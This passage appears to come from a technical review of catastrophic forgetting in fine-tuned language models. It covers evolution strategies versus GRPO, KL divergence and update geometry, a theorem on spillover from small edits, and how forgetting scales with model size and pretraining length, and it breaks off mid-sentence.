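In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on four mathematics and reasoning tasks, with 200 examples per task. They used 30 copies of the model for evolution strategies and 30 answers per question for GRPO. GRPO reached the higher peak score in seven of eight comparisons, usually by no more than about four points. The gap was much larger for Llama on Countdown, where GRPO scored 37.6% and evolution strategies scored 15.2%.

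To measure forgetting, Qwen was trained on Countdown and tested on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. HellaSwag accuracy held steady under GRPO. Under evolution strategies it fell by about 10% from its best level, and it kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off at around 200 steps. This continued fall looks more like decay than a trade-off with Countdown accuracy. A random walk would produce such decay, because it continues whether or not the model is still improving on Countdown. After 500 steps, the evolution-strategies update was about a thousand times as large as GRPO's.

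This was one model, one training task and one test of forgetting. Hoy and colleagues went further by training Qwen3-4B on four tasks in sequence and testing it after each on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. They used no KL penalty, which removes one possible reason for GRPO's stability. The MMLU columns give the change from the original model in percentage points:

| After training on | Squared norm, evolution strategies | MMLU, evolution strategies | Squared norm, GRPO | MMLU, GRPO |
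|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 7,600 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Mathematics | 15,100 | −1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Chemistry | 22,500 | −2.9 | 2.7 | +0.5 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 29,900 | −3.7 | 3.4 | +0.8 |

Under evolution strategies, the loss grew roughly in proportion to the squared norm, consistent with the size prediction. But there are only four data points, and anything else that increased from stage to stage would fit about as well. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the ranking of the methods reversed, with evolution strategies gaining 2.2 points and GRPO losing 1.3. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so differences this small could be due to chance.

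Training with evolution strategies also reduced accuracy on earlier tasks in the sequence. Across three runs, average Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% just after training on that task to 64.9% at the end of the sequence, while under GRPO it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, the model lost about half of its Countdown gain under evolution strategies and none of it under GRPO. These runs used 100 steps per task. With 300 steps, evolution strategies produced higher scores on each task trained alone but more forgetting when the tasks were trained in sequence.

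Ba and colleagues dispute that forgetting is the usual result. They trained three models on GSM8K, with computing matched between the methods, and tested them on five other tasks. The changes in single-answer accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Model | GSM8K, evolution strategies | Other tasks, evolution strategies | GSM8K, GRPO | Other tasks, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +2.9 | +0.1 | +7.8 | +0.7 |
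| Llama-3.2-3B | +3.9 | +1.5 | +7.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.8 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.9 |

Evolution strategies moved these models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet average accuracy on the other tasks barely fell in any of them. Ba and colleagues attribute the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues saw to overfitting on a small training set. That is plausible, and Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task. But the two smaller models learned only about half as much from evolution strategies as from GRPO, so the updates being compared were not equally successful. The 7-billion-parameter model, the largest in these comparisons, already scored 91.8% on GSM8K and learned almost nothing from either method, so it is a poor test of whether larger models lose less on other tasks for the same amount of learning.

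GRPO also has a side effect that single-answer accuracy doesn't measure. When Ba and colleagues allowed 32 attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, Llama's average on the other tasks rose by 2.2 points under evolution strategies and fell by 1.6 under GRPO. The two Qwen models showed the same contrast. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on fewer ways of answering, which helps on the first attempt but can make rarer correct answers too unlikely to be sampled.

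### Length and direction

If harm depended only on an update's norm, GRPO's small loss on IFEval would imply a loss of more than 11,000 points under evolution strategies. The directions of the updates must therefore differ greatly in how much harm they do per unit of length. Hoy and colleagues tested this by moving the weights along each update's direction in small steps. Over the same distance, GRPO's direction raised accuracy on the target task faster but also lowered MMLU and IFEval scores faster. The evolution-strategies direction did about as much damage as a random one.

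They also tested models whose weights lay on the straight line between the two trained solutions. Accuracy on the trained tasks changed smoothly, without a dip in the middle. The two updates were nearly perpendicular, so most of the distance between the solutions must lie in directions that hardly affect those tasks.

Ba and colleagues also reset the weights that had changed least to their original values, and accuracy on the target task stayed broadly stable until they had undone most of the changes. They conclude that a small set of large changes accounts for the improvement on the task. But a random walk would produce changes of much the same sizes. In the three models above, the largest 7% or so of the changes accounted for 37% to 41% of the squared norm, compared with about 36% in a bell curve. A weight can change a lot by chance, so the size of its change alone is weak evidence that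 the weight matters.

Abdi and colleagues propose that GRPO forgets less partly because its updates are sparse, with about 95% of weights hardly changing. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) traced such sparsity to rounding. Models often store weights in a 16-bit format that cannot register very small changes. Training with 32-bit numbers eliminated the sparsity without changing performance.

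The harm from a given amount of noise also depends on how well trained the model is. Dailey and colleagues added noise to Qwen2.5-7B at several points during training on Countdown and Sudoku. Before training, stronger noise spread the rewards more widely but hardly changed their average. After 100 steps, stronger noise lowered the average reward, and after 500 steps it did so more consistently. The approximation for random noise predicts this, because its curvature term outweighs its gradient term near an optimum.

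So update size predicts forgetting reasonably well among updates of one kind, but not across methods. A long step in directions of low curvature causes little forgetting per unit of length. It still causes some, because few directions are perfectly flat for every ability, and evolution strategies move far enough for the effects of small curvatures to add up.

### KL divergence as a measure of size

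A better measure of update size would count only parameter changes that affect the model's behavior. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for such a measure while studying why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, under dozens of settings, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar scores on the new task, supervised fine-tuning had damaged old abilities much more than reinforcement learning had. They found the same gap in a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model.

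To test many possible explanations, they built a small version of the problem. They trained a three-layer network to tell even digits from odd ones and to recognize items of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured what it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could be right in many different ways. They then fitted a curve to forgetting against each candidate measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains:

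| Measure of the update | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of the old outputs from the new, on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL divergence of the new outputs from the old, on the new task | 0.93 |
| Change in weights, weighted by curvature on the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Sum of absolute changes in weights | 0.34 |

In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71. Divergence on digits predicted forgetting on clothing surprisingly well, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain this. The weak result for curvature-weighted change fits poorly with the quadratic theory of harm, since that measure is close to ½ΔᵀHΔ. The updates may have been too large for the quadratic approximation, or the calculation may have ignored interactions between weights, as practical estimates of curvature often do.

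A further experiment supports a causal role for KL divergence. For each digit, the team calculated the correct labels that would change the network's outputs least and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. Model size made little difference to the trade-off, as supervised fine-tuning on the science questions weakened old abilities in much the same way at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

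### Whose answers the model learns from

Reinforcement learning tends to keep KL divergence low because it trains on the model's own answers (on-policy data). For example, a model might give 60% of its probability to correct answers, spread over several wordings. If training removes the wrong answers and scales up the right ones proportionally, the KL divergence of the new outputs from the old is 0.51, the lowest possible for a model that is always right. Supervised examples might instead teach one correct wording that the model used only 1% of the time. A model that learns to give that wording every time is equally accurate, but its divergence is 4.6. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges on the solution with the lowest divergence.

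In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On Countdown, supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised the Countdown score by 60.4 points and slightly improved performance on the other tasks. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases, and a simpler algorithm that does not compare answers within a group caused almost as little forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

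Chen and colleagues explain this with a simulation in which the model's output distribution has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Reinforcement learning moves the new peak toward the target and leaves the old one nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning takes probability from the old peak to cover the target. Reinforcement learning loses this advantage if the model starts with a single peak, and the advantage shrinks as the target moves further from anything the model already produces. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for mixtures of this kind, including a bound on how strongly reinforcement learning pulls on the old peak.

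One of their results is hard to reconcile with the theory of lowest divergence. They fine-tuned each model on correct answers it had written before training, the distribution the theory identifies as closest to the original, but forgetting was still severe. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after learning MMLU this way, and its KL divergence was about ten times GRPO's. A likely reason is that repeated training on a fixed sample teaches the model those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from.

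### Where KL divergence misleads

Across all the models, methods and tasks that Chen and colleagues compared, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, an R² of only 0.27. The correlation is weak partly because divergences on different tasks are not comparable. GRPO on Countdown gave Llama-3.2-1B a divergence of 70.6 and no forgetting, while supervised fine-tuning on MMLU gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14 points. Within each model and task, though, GRPO always had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting.

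Evolution strategies also compute rewards from answers that copies of the model write, yet they can cause forgetting, so learning from its own answers cannot be enough to prevent a model from forgetting. Abdi and colleagues found that KL divergence tracked forgetting under evolution strategies but not under GRPO, where HellaSwag accuracy stayed level over a wide range of divergences. In Hoy and colleagues' runs, training on Countdown changed the model's Countdown outputs more under GRPO (0.38) than under evolution strategies (0.21), yet the two models had the same MMLU score afterwards.

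The curvature formula suggests why. For a small update Δ, the KL divergence on a set of prompts is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the curvature matrix measured on those prompts. Forgetting depends on the curvature for the old tasks, so divergence on the new task should predict it well only among updates that change old and new outputs in similar proportions. These proportions differ between evolution strategies and GRPO. Hoy and colleagues found that the average divergence on the other tasks was 53% of the divergence on the trained task for evolution strategies and 23% for GRPO, though the ratio for evolution strategies varied widely across three runs. When they trained on mathematics, the median divergence on chemistry was 0.31 for evolution strategies and 0.01 for GRPO.

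*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same point with a theorem that bounds the loss on an old task by the KL divergence on that task's prompts. Penalizing divergence on the new task protects the old one only if the two tasks have similar data. Measuring divergence on old tasks requires prompts for each of them, and Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task because a general-purpose model has too many earlier abilities to list.

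## A theorem on the side effects of small edits

Updates of the same length can do very different amounts of damage depending on their direction, which is determined by the training examples. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) formalize this observation as a theorem. It gives conditions under which fine-tuning on a few examples must change the outputs on other inputs, even if the weights barely move. They call this change "spillover". Emergent misalignment was one of their motives, but the theorem covers any differentiable model.

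### The directions that training can use

For a model whose output is a single number, the Jacobian at an input is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. If the Jacobian is (2, 0, −1), raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.02, while raising the second weight by the same amount has almost no effect. A model with several outputs has one such list for each output.

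With squared loss, the gradient from one training example is that example's Jacobian multiplied by the model's current error on it. A step of gradient descent therefore changes the weights by a linear combination of the examples' Jacobians. The set of all such combinations, taken at the original weights, is the fine-tuning tangent space. With 32 examples and one output, this space has at most 32 dimensions, even in a model with a billion weights. A random mutation in Fisher's model, by contrast, can go in any direction.

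Spillover is half the average squared change in output on some other set of inputs, such as those of another task. A small change Δ in the weights changes the output at input x by JₓΔ, where Jₓ is the Jacobian there, so the spillover is about

½E[(JₓΔ)²] = ½ΔᵀKΔ, where K = E[JₓᵀJₓ]

This is the quadratic formula for harm again, with K as the curvature matrix.

Tangent-space overlap, γ, measures how strongly the directions available to training affect the outputs on other inputs. Its square is the smallest value of vᵀKv/‖v‖² over all directions v in the fine-tuning tangent space. If γ² is 0.09, every step of length 1 that training can take changes those outputs by at least 0.3 (as a root mean square). If any available direction leaves them unchanged, γ is zero.

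### The bound and its proof for a linear model

Let r be the list of errors that fine-tuning has to remove, and let σ be the most that a weight change of length 1 can change the outputs on the training examples. The theorem is

spillover ≥ c(γ‖r‖/σ)²

where c is a positive constant that is the same for every model. If the outputs are linear in the weights, c is ½ and the proof is short. Write J for the matrix that stacks the training examples' Jacobians.

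1. Training removes every error, so JΔ = −r.
2. A weight change of length ‖Δ‖ changes the training outputs by at most σ‖Δ‖. Hence ‖r‖ ≤ σ‖Δ‖, and ‖Δ‖ is at least ‖r‖/σ.
3. Each training step is a sum of multiples of the rows of J, which never change in a linear model, so Δ lies in the fine-tuning tangent space.
4. By the definition of overlap, ΔᵀKΔ ≥ γ²‖Δ‖².
5. The spillover is ½ΔᵀKΔ, which is at least ½γ²‖Δ‖², and by line 2 at least ½(γ‖r‖/σ)².

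The paper's own version of this chain drops the ½ partway through, which does no harm because the general theorem leaves c unspecified.

Because neural networks are nonlinear, their outputs deviate from the straight-line prediction as the weights move. The Jacobians also change direction, so later steps can leave the original tangent space. Awasthi and colleagues show that both errors grow with the square of ‖r‖, while the main change in the outputs grows in proportion to ‖r‖. For a small enough edit, the main change therefore outweighs the errors, and the bound still holds with a smaller constant.

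Springer and colleagues consider the turning that this proof treats as an error to be the main source of harm. They set aside the simpler case that the spillover theorem covers, where updates overlap with the sensitive directions from the start and harm grows with the square of training time. The theorem gives a minimum for the harm but no maximum, so a low overlap does not guarantee that an edit is safe.

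### Why a shorter step does not help

Developers who worry about side effects often penalize distance from the original weights. But line 2 of the proof shows that a successful edit must move the weights by at least ‖r‖/σ. In a linear model, gradient descent already finds the shortest update that fits the examples, so a penalty can shorten it only by making the edit incomplete. With a single training example, a penalty that halves the update cuts the spillover to a quarter but also halves the intended change, which is the same result as training for half the change without a penalty.

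An update can have smaller side effects than the shortest update that makes the same edit. Suppose a linear model's output is edited at an input x, and z is another input. Both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.3. The shortest update that raises the output at x by 1 is Δ = x, which also raises the output at z by 0.3. The update Δ = (x − 0.3z)/0.91 is about 5% longer, but it raises the output at x by 1 without changing the output at z. Finding it requires knowing z in advance. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that reliable fine-tuning may need methods that control an update's direction as well as its size.

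*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports a similar result from experiments at several model scales. Models that moved equally far from their original weights lost different amounts of broad ability. Under fixed training conditions, progress on the narrow task and loss of broad ability followed a single curve, and many stabilizing methods mainly changed how fast a model moved along it. Turning the updates toward directions of lower curvature preserved more broad ability at the same training performance.

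### Width and shared directions

A toy example shows what the theorem implies for model size. The example and the lesson for genetics drawn from it are inferences and do not come from the paper. Suppose a linear model multiplies each of D input numbers by its own weight and outputs the sum. Fine-tuning has to raise the output by 1 on one input x of length 1. The Jacobian at x is x itself, so the tangent space is a single line and the update is Δ = x. On any other input of length 1, the output changes by the cosine between that input and x.

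If the other inputs point in random directions, their squared cosine with x averages 1/D, so the spillover is 1/(2D). If each has a cosine of 0.3 with x, the spillover is ½ × 0.3² = 0.045 for any D.

| Other inputs | D = 100 | D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| All with a cosine of 0.3 to the edited input | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 1% with a cosine of 0.3, the rest random | 0.0054 | 0.0005 |

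The paper's result for linear models with normally distributed inputs behaves the same way. Its lower bound is proportional to

‖r‖² Tr(Σ₁Σ₂)/Tr(Σ₁)²

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the training inputs and the other inputs. If both sets spread evenly over D directions with a total variance of 1, the ratio of traces is 1/D. If both lie in the same six directions, it is 1/6 however many unused dimensions surround them.

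The toy example suggests that extra dimensions protect traits unrelated to the target, as they do against a random mutation of fixed length in Fisher's model, but don't protect traits that share a direction with the target. In the last row of the table, the 1% of related inputs account for 8% of the spillover at D = 100 and 90% at D = 10,000. A benchmark unrelated to the fine-tuning data would therefore miss most of the spillover in the larger model.

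Unrelated directions seem to overlap less in larger language models. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the vectors that models use to score each possible next token. In four model families, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/width. This supports the toy example only by analogy, because the vectors are not Jacobians. They also estimate that the number of parameters rises as about the 2.5th power of width, so a model with a hundred times as many parameters is only about six times as wide. They add that models above 70 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly by adding layers.

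Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They pretrained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new tasks at controlled frequencies, and found that the gradients of different tasks interfered less in the larger models. They also give a second reason why size helps. A task changes the weights only to the extent that the model still makes errors on it. A large model can reduce its errors on common tasks almost to zero, after which those tasks stop overwriting rare ones. When they withheld a rare task from small simulated networks for 1,280 steps at a time, narrow networks lost what they had learned about it before the next exposure, while wide ones mostly kept it.

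In the theorem's terms, the second advantage is a smaller r. It probably helps less in fine-tuning, because developers ask for behaviour that the model does not yet show, which makes r substantial whatever the model's size.

### Testing overlap against distance

Awasthi and colleagues tested whether an edit spreads mostly to nearby inputs. They used a linear model, a two-layer network and a small network with one attention layer, the component that lets a language model relate the words in a text to one another. Each input was a sequence of five 80-dimensional vectors and came from one of two populations, A or B. Each population lay close to a six-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces shared from zero to six directions. The researchers trained each model on both populations, then fine-tuned it on a few inputs from A with altered labels and measured how much its outputs on B changed.

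With 32 fine-tuning examples and 40 trials, the average squared change on B was:

| Model | No shared directions | All six shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| Attention | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

The average squared distance between an input from A and one from B is the same in both columns, so distance cannot explain the rise. The same ordering held for training sets of 8 to 100 examples, and the spillover stayed close to zero throughout when there were no shared directions.

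When all six directions are shared, A and B are the same population, and researchers would normally call the spillover generalization. The paper's formula for the altered labels gives an average squared shift of about 0.16 in the labels on A, so the models changed their outputs on B by about as much as the new labels required on A. The theorem's definition of spillover includes both welcome and harmful changes. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a model on 32 sums wants the result to spread to other sums, which requires a high overlap.

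A second experiment gave the populations the same centre but different spreads, so that inputs from B lay further from the fine-tuning examples. B's variance was up to 80 times A's according to the main text, or 64 times according to the appendix. Spillover grew with this distance. This shows that distant inputs are not necessarily safe, but it is weaker evidence for overlap than the first experiment. A linear model responds more strongly to longer input vectors whatever their direction, so its spillover should rise in proportion to the variance anyway.

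The researchers also fine-tuned the attention model on 100 examples with a penalty on distance from the original weights. The penalty shortened the updates substantially, but spillover remained large when the overlap between the two populations was high.

### Few examples, small updates

The bound weakens as the training set grows, because γ depends on the least harmful direction that training can use, and more examples supply more directions. Suppose that in the toy model with D = 10,000, all the other inputs have a cosine of 0.3 with x, and we add a second edited input that is perpendicular to x and otherwise unrelated to the other inputs. Raising both outputs by 1 still causes a spillover of 0.045. But γ² drops from 0.09 to about 0.0001, and the guaranteed minimum also drops to about 0.0001, so the theorem accounts for almost none of the spillover.

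In a language model this could happen with a single example, because the theorem counts one direction for every output of every example and a language model outputs a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens. The experiments avoid the problem by using models with one output. The theorem also assumes squared loss, while language models train on log-probabilities or rewards. Awasthi and colleagues offer the theorem as a plausible explanation for side effects in language models and say that confirming it would take a more detailed study of real fine-tuning.

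The proof also assumes that the update is small enough for the outputs to change almost linearly with the weights, which researchers call lazy training. Fine-tuning does not always work this way, but *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) shows that a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights brings it closer to lazy training. The paper's upper bound on that distance grows in proportion to training time without the penalty, but levels off with it. A penalty that developers add to prevent side effects may therefore create the conditions in which the spillover theorem applies.

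Laziness also affects how well width protects against forgetting. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021) found that wider networks forgot much less when they learned tasks in sequence. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) later reported that this advantage disappeared when the networks were trained to convergence on each task.

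In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) reconciled the two results by widening image classifiers under two scaling rules. Under the first, a network's internal features change less during training as it gets wider, and forgetting fell with width. Under the second, the features change as much at every width, and width did not reduce forgetting. They argue that longer training also removed the benefit of width in the 2023 experiments, because it gave the features more time to change. The toy model has fixed features, so it belongs with the networks that forgot less as they got wider. However, Graldi and colleagues trained their classifiers from scratch, while a language model starts fine-tuning with features it has already learned.

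## Forgetting measured across model sizes

The theory leaves open whether larger models should forget more during fine-tuning, since they have more width but also more behaviours to disturb. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning models of several sizes on the same data and measuring what each one loses. The most systematic experiment found much less forgetting in larger models. Other experiments found more forgetting or no trend, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measured forgetting and chose training settings.

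### A formula for forgetting

For *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), Bethune, Grangier and colleagues at Apple pretrained five language models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 12 kinds of text, including arXiv papers, Wikipedia articles, computer code and Enron emails, using five dataset sizes from 300,000 to 30 million tokens. They also mixed in pretraining data at five rates from zero to 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs.

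They found that one formula described the rise in pretraining loss in every domain:

rise in pretraining loss = A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct tokens in the fine-tuning set, and p is the share of pretraining data in the mix. The other symbols are constants fitted separately to each domain. α sets how fast forgetting falls as models grow, β sets how fast it rises with more fine-tuning data, and A sets the overall scale. B measures how well the mixed-in data protects the model. E is the part of the rise that remains no matter how large the model is.

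For arXiv, A is 1,523, B is 544, α is 0.74, β is 0.30 and E is 0.06. With 30 million tokens of arXiv papers, the formula gives these rises in loss:

| Parameters | No pretraining data mixed in | 1% mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 109 million | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 334 million | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 665 million | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.11 | 0.07 |

A rise of 0.68 means the probability the model gives to the correct next token typically halves, and a rise of 0.11 means it falls by about a tenth. Mixing in 1% of pretraining data multiplies N in the formula by 1 + 544 × 0.01 = 6.44, so the smallest model forgets only as much as a model with 264 million parameters would without that data.

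More than half of the largest model's rise comes from E, which has little to do with arXiv. The learning rate η, the step size in gradient descent, shrinks during pretraining to a hundredth of its peak. Bethune and colleagues restarted it at a thirtieth of the peak for fine-tuning. They explain that this increase undoes some of the benefit of the earlier decay, and would do so even if the model kept training only on pretraining data.

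### Near and distant domains

Forgetting also depends on how far the new text lies from the old. DM Mathematics, a collection of mathematics problems, differs greatly from the web text that the models learned from, while Wikipedia resembles it. For 30 million tokens, the fitted constants give:

| Fine-tuning text | 41 million parameters | 1.27 billion parameters | 41 million, with 1% mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
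| DM Mathematics | 1.82 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| arXiv | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Using a larger model and mixing in old data both reduce forgetting most in the domains where it is worst. The mixing coefficient B is 9,135 for DM Mathematics and 287 for Wikipedia, so mixing in 1% old data reduces forgetting far more in DM Mathematics, the distant domain.

The spillover theorem of Awasthi and colleagues offers a partial explanation. Its lower bound on side effects grows with the square of the errors that fine-tuning has to remove. A model trained on web pages probably makes larger errors on unfamiliar mathematics than on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia should also improve some of the model's predictions on similar web pages, which would offset some of the forgetting.

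### What else changed with size

The five models differed in the amount of pretraining data as well as in size. Bethune and colleagues aimed for 100 pretraining tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 100 billion tokens and the smallest on 5.1 billion. The actual ratio fell from about 124 tokens per parameter in the smallest model to 79 in the largest, which may have left the largest with more unused capacity. Pretraining every size on every amount of data would have separated the effects of size and data, but it would have cost too much.

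The two largest models were also fine-tuned at a lower learning rate, 0.00001 instead of the 0.000033 used for the other three, and a lower rate can itself reduce forgetting. One of the team's checks suggests that this is not the main explanation. They fitted the formula to only the three smaller models, on the smaller datasets, and it predicted the pretraining losses of the two larger ones with an average error of 0.83%. But that is a percentage of the whole loss. If the loss is 3, the error is about 0.025, nearly a quarter of the largest model's rise on arXiv, so the check can't rule out a moderate effect of the learning rate.

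Each run also stopped when its loss on unseen text from the target domain was lowest, so the models may have trained for different numbers of steps. If large models reach that point sooner, some of their apparent robustness comes from shorter training.

Even in these data, larger models forget more when forgetting is measured by the computing time it wastes. On arXiv, the smaller models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while the larger ones kept most of theirs. But each small improvement in a large model's loss takes an enormous amount of computing, so the progress the larger models lost had taken more computing time to make.

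### Size or pretraining

Earlier evidence that larger models forget less came mainly from image recognition. Ramasesh and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, taught pretrained networks to recognize five kinds of object and then five others. A network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first five, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. Among networks that had not been pretrained, larger ones did not clearly forget less, even when the researchers limited the pretrained networks' starting accuracy to match theirs. Longer pretraining also reduced forgetting.

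The researchers suspected that the networks represented different classes of object separately. The average overlap between the internal representations of two classes, where zero means perpendicular, was 0.91 in a network trained from scratch and 0.47 in a pretrained one of the same size. Among pretrained networks, overlap fell as size increased. This agrees with the argument from width, though the researchers did not show that lower overlap caused the lower forgetting.

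In a brief test on language models, they trained models of 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. The best combined accuracy on the two rose with model size. Larger models predict both kinds of text better to begin with, so the combined score reflects both ability and retention.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, separated the effects of model size and pretraining by varying one at a time. They first pretrained copies of a 6-million-parameter model on different amounts of English and fine-tuned them all to the same loss on Spanish. Copies pretrained on more English forgot more of it. They then pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss on English, and the larger ones forgot less.

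They attribute both results to limited capacity. Language models store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a 6-million-parameter model can hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes. After 100 billion tokens of pretraining, such a model is nearly full, and it can learn Spanish only by overwriting English. A copy pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter still had room for both languages. Most of these experiments used models of no more than 46 million parameters, but small models are also trained this heavily in practice, with some commercial ones trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter.

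That longer pretraining helped the image networks need not contradict this, since those networks may have had plenty of unused capacity. Ramasesh and colleagues also measured how much a network forgot of a task it had only just learned, while Marek and colleagues measured how much it forgot of its pretraining.

### Why longer pretraining can make a model fragile

The same effect appears in OLMo-1B, an open model of more ordinary size, with about a billion parameters. Its developers released copies saved during pretraining, and Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned these copies to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was about 2% worse on standard benchmarks and up to 3% worse at following instructions, the skill that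 fine-tuning was meant to improve. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

No such reversal appeared in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The capacity argument would predict this, since the larger model had seen only about a seventh as many tokens per parameter, but the larger model might also show the reversal with more pretraining.

To find the cause, they pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters for varying lengths of time and added random noise to the weights. Noise of the same strength did more harm to models that had trained longer. In Fisher's model, the average harm from a random step of a given size rises only if the sum of the curvatures rises. It does not depend on the distance to the optimum, so being nearer the optimum cannot explain the result.

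The paper derives such a rise in a simple network that multiplies two d by d matrices and learns a series of features, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s². It also creates new directions in which noise can do damage. If each weight receives noise with variance γ², the expected extra damage is 2dγ²s, so the loss after noise changes by

(2dγ² − s)s

Suppose that 2dγ² is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 then lowers the loss by 3 even after noise, but a feature of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. The late, weak features therefore improve the network only when no noise is added. Fine-tuning has a similar effect in this network. It alters each learned feature separately, so every additional feature that the new task needs at a different strength adds to the damage.

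Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute catastrophic overtraining more to the learning rate than to the number of tokens. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom of the loss valley by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is above 2, the distance grows and the weights leave the valley. A learning rate of 0.001 therefore limits the curvature to 2,000, and a rate of 0.0001 raises the limit to 20,000. As the rate decays late in pretraining, the weights can settle into much sharper valleys. Practical training methods complicate this calculation, but the pattern appeared in real models.

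SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, kept its learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then lowered it. Its sensitivity to noise stayed level while the rate was constant and rose steeply as the rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation.

Their account matters for the OLMo result, because the copies that had seen more tokens also had lower learning rates. But it does not explain the whole effect of tokens. Springer, Goyal and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in every run of their small models, and longer pretraining still made the models more fragile.

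### Studies in which larger models forgot more

The best-known result in the other direction is from Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained BLOOMZ models of 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters on five writing tasks in sequence, such as simplifying text and composing headlines. They measured forgetting as the percentage of its original benchmark score that a model lost, averaged over the five stages. On the MMLU test of knowledge, forgetting rose from 9.5% in the smallest model to 18.4% in the largest.

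MMLU offers four answers per question, so guessing scores about 25%. The smallest model began at 27.2% and had almost nothing to lose, while the largest began at 33.1% and ended at 25.6%. The team's reading-comprehension test also has four options, but the models started well above chance on it, so it gives a fairer comparison:

| BLOOMZ model | Score before | Score after | Share of score lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
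|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 36.8 | 27.3 | 26% | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 42.7 | 30.1 | 29% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 48.3 | 31.4 | 35% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 48.8 | 33.1 | 32% | 66% |

Subtracting the score expected from guessing reverses the comparison between the smallest and largest models. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may lose more because they start higher. Models of similar size also differed widely. The original LLaMA-7B lost 34.6% of its MMLU score by the paper's measure, while BLOOM-7.1B lost 13.5%.

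A high starting score cannot fully explain the results in Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. This team at IBM fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with LoRA on 1,000 examples of each of five similar writing tasks, and tested them on six general benchmarks:

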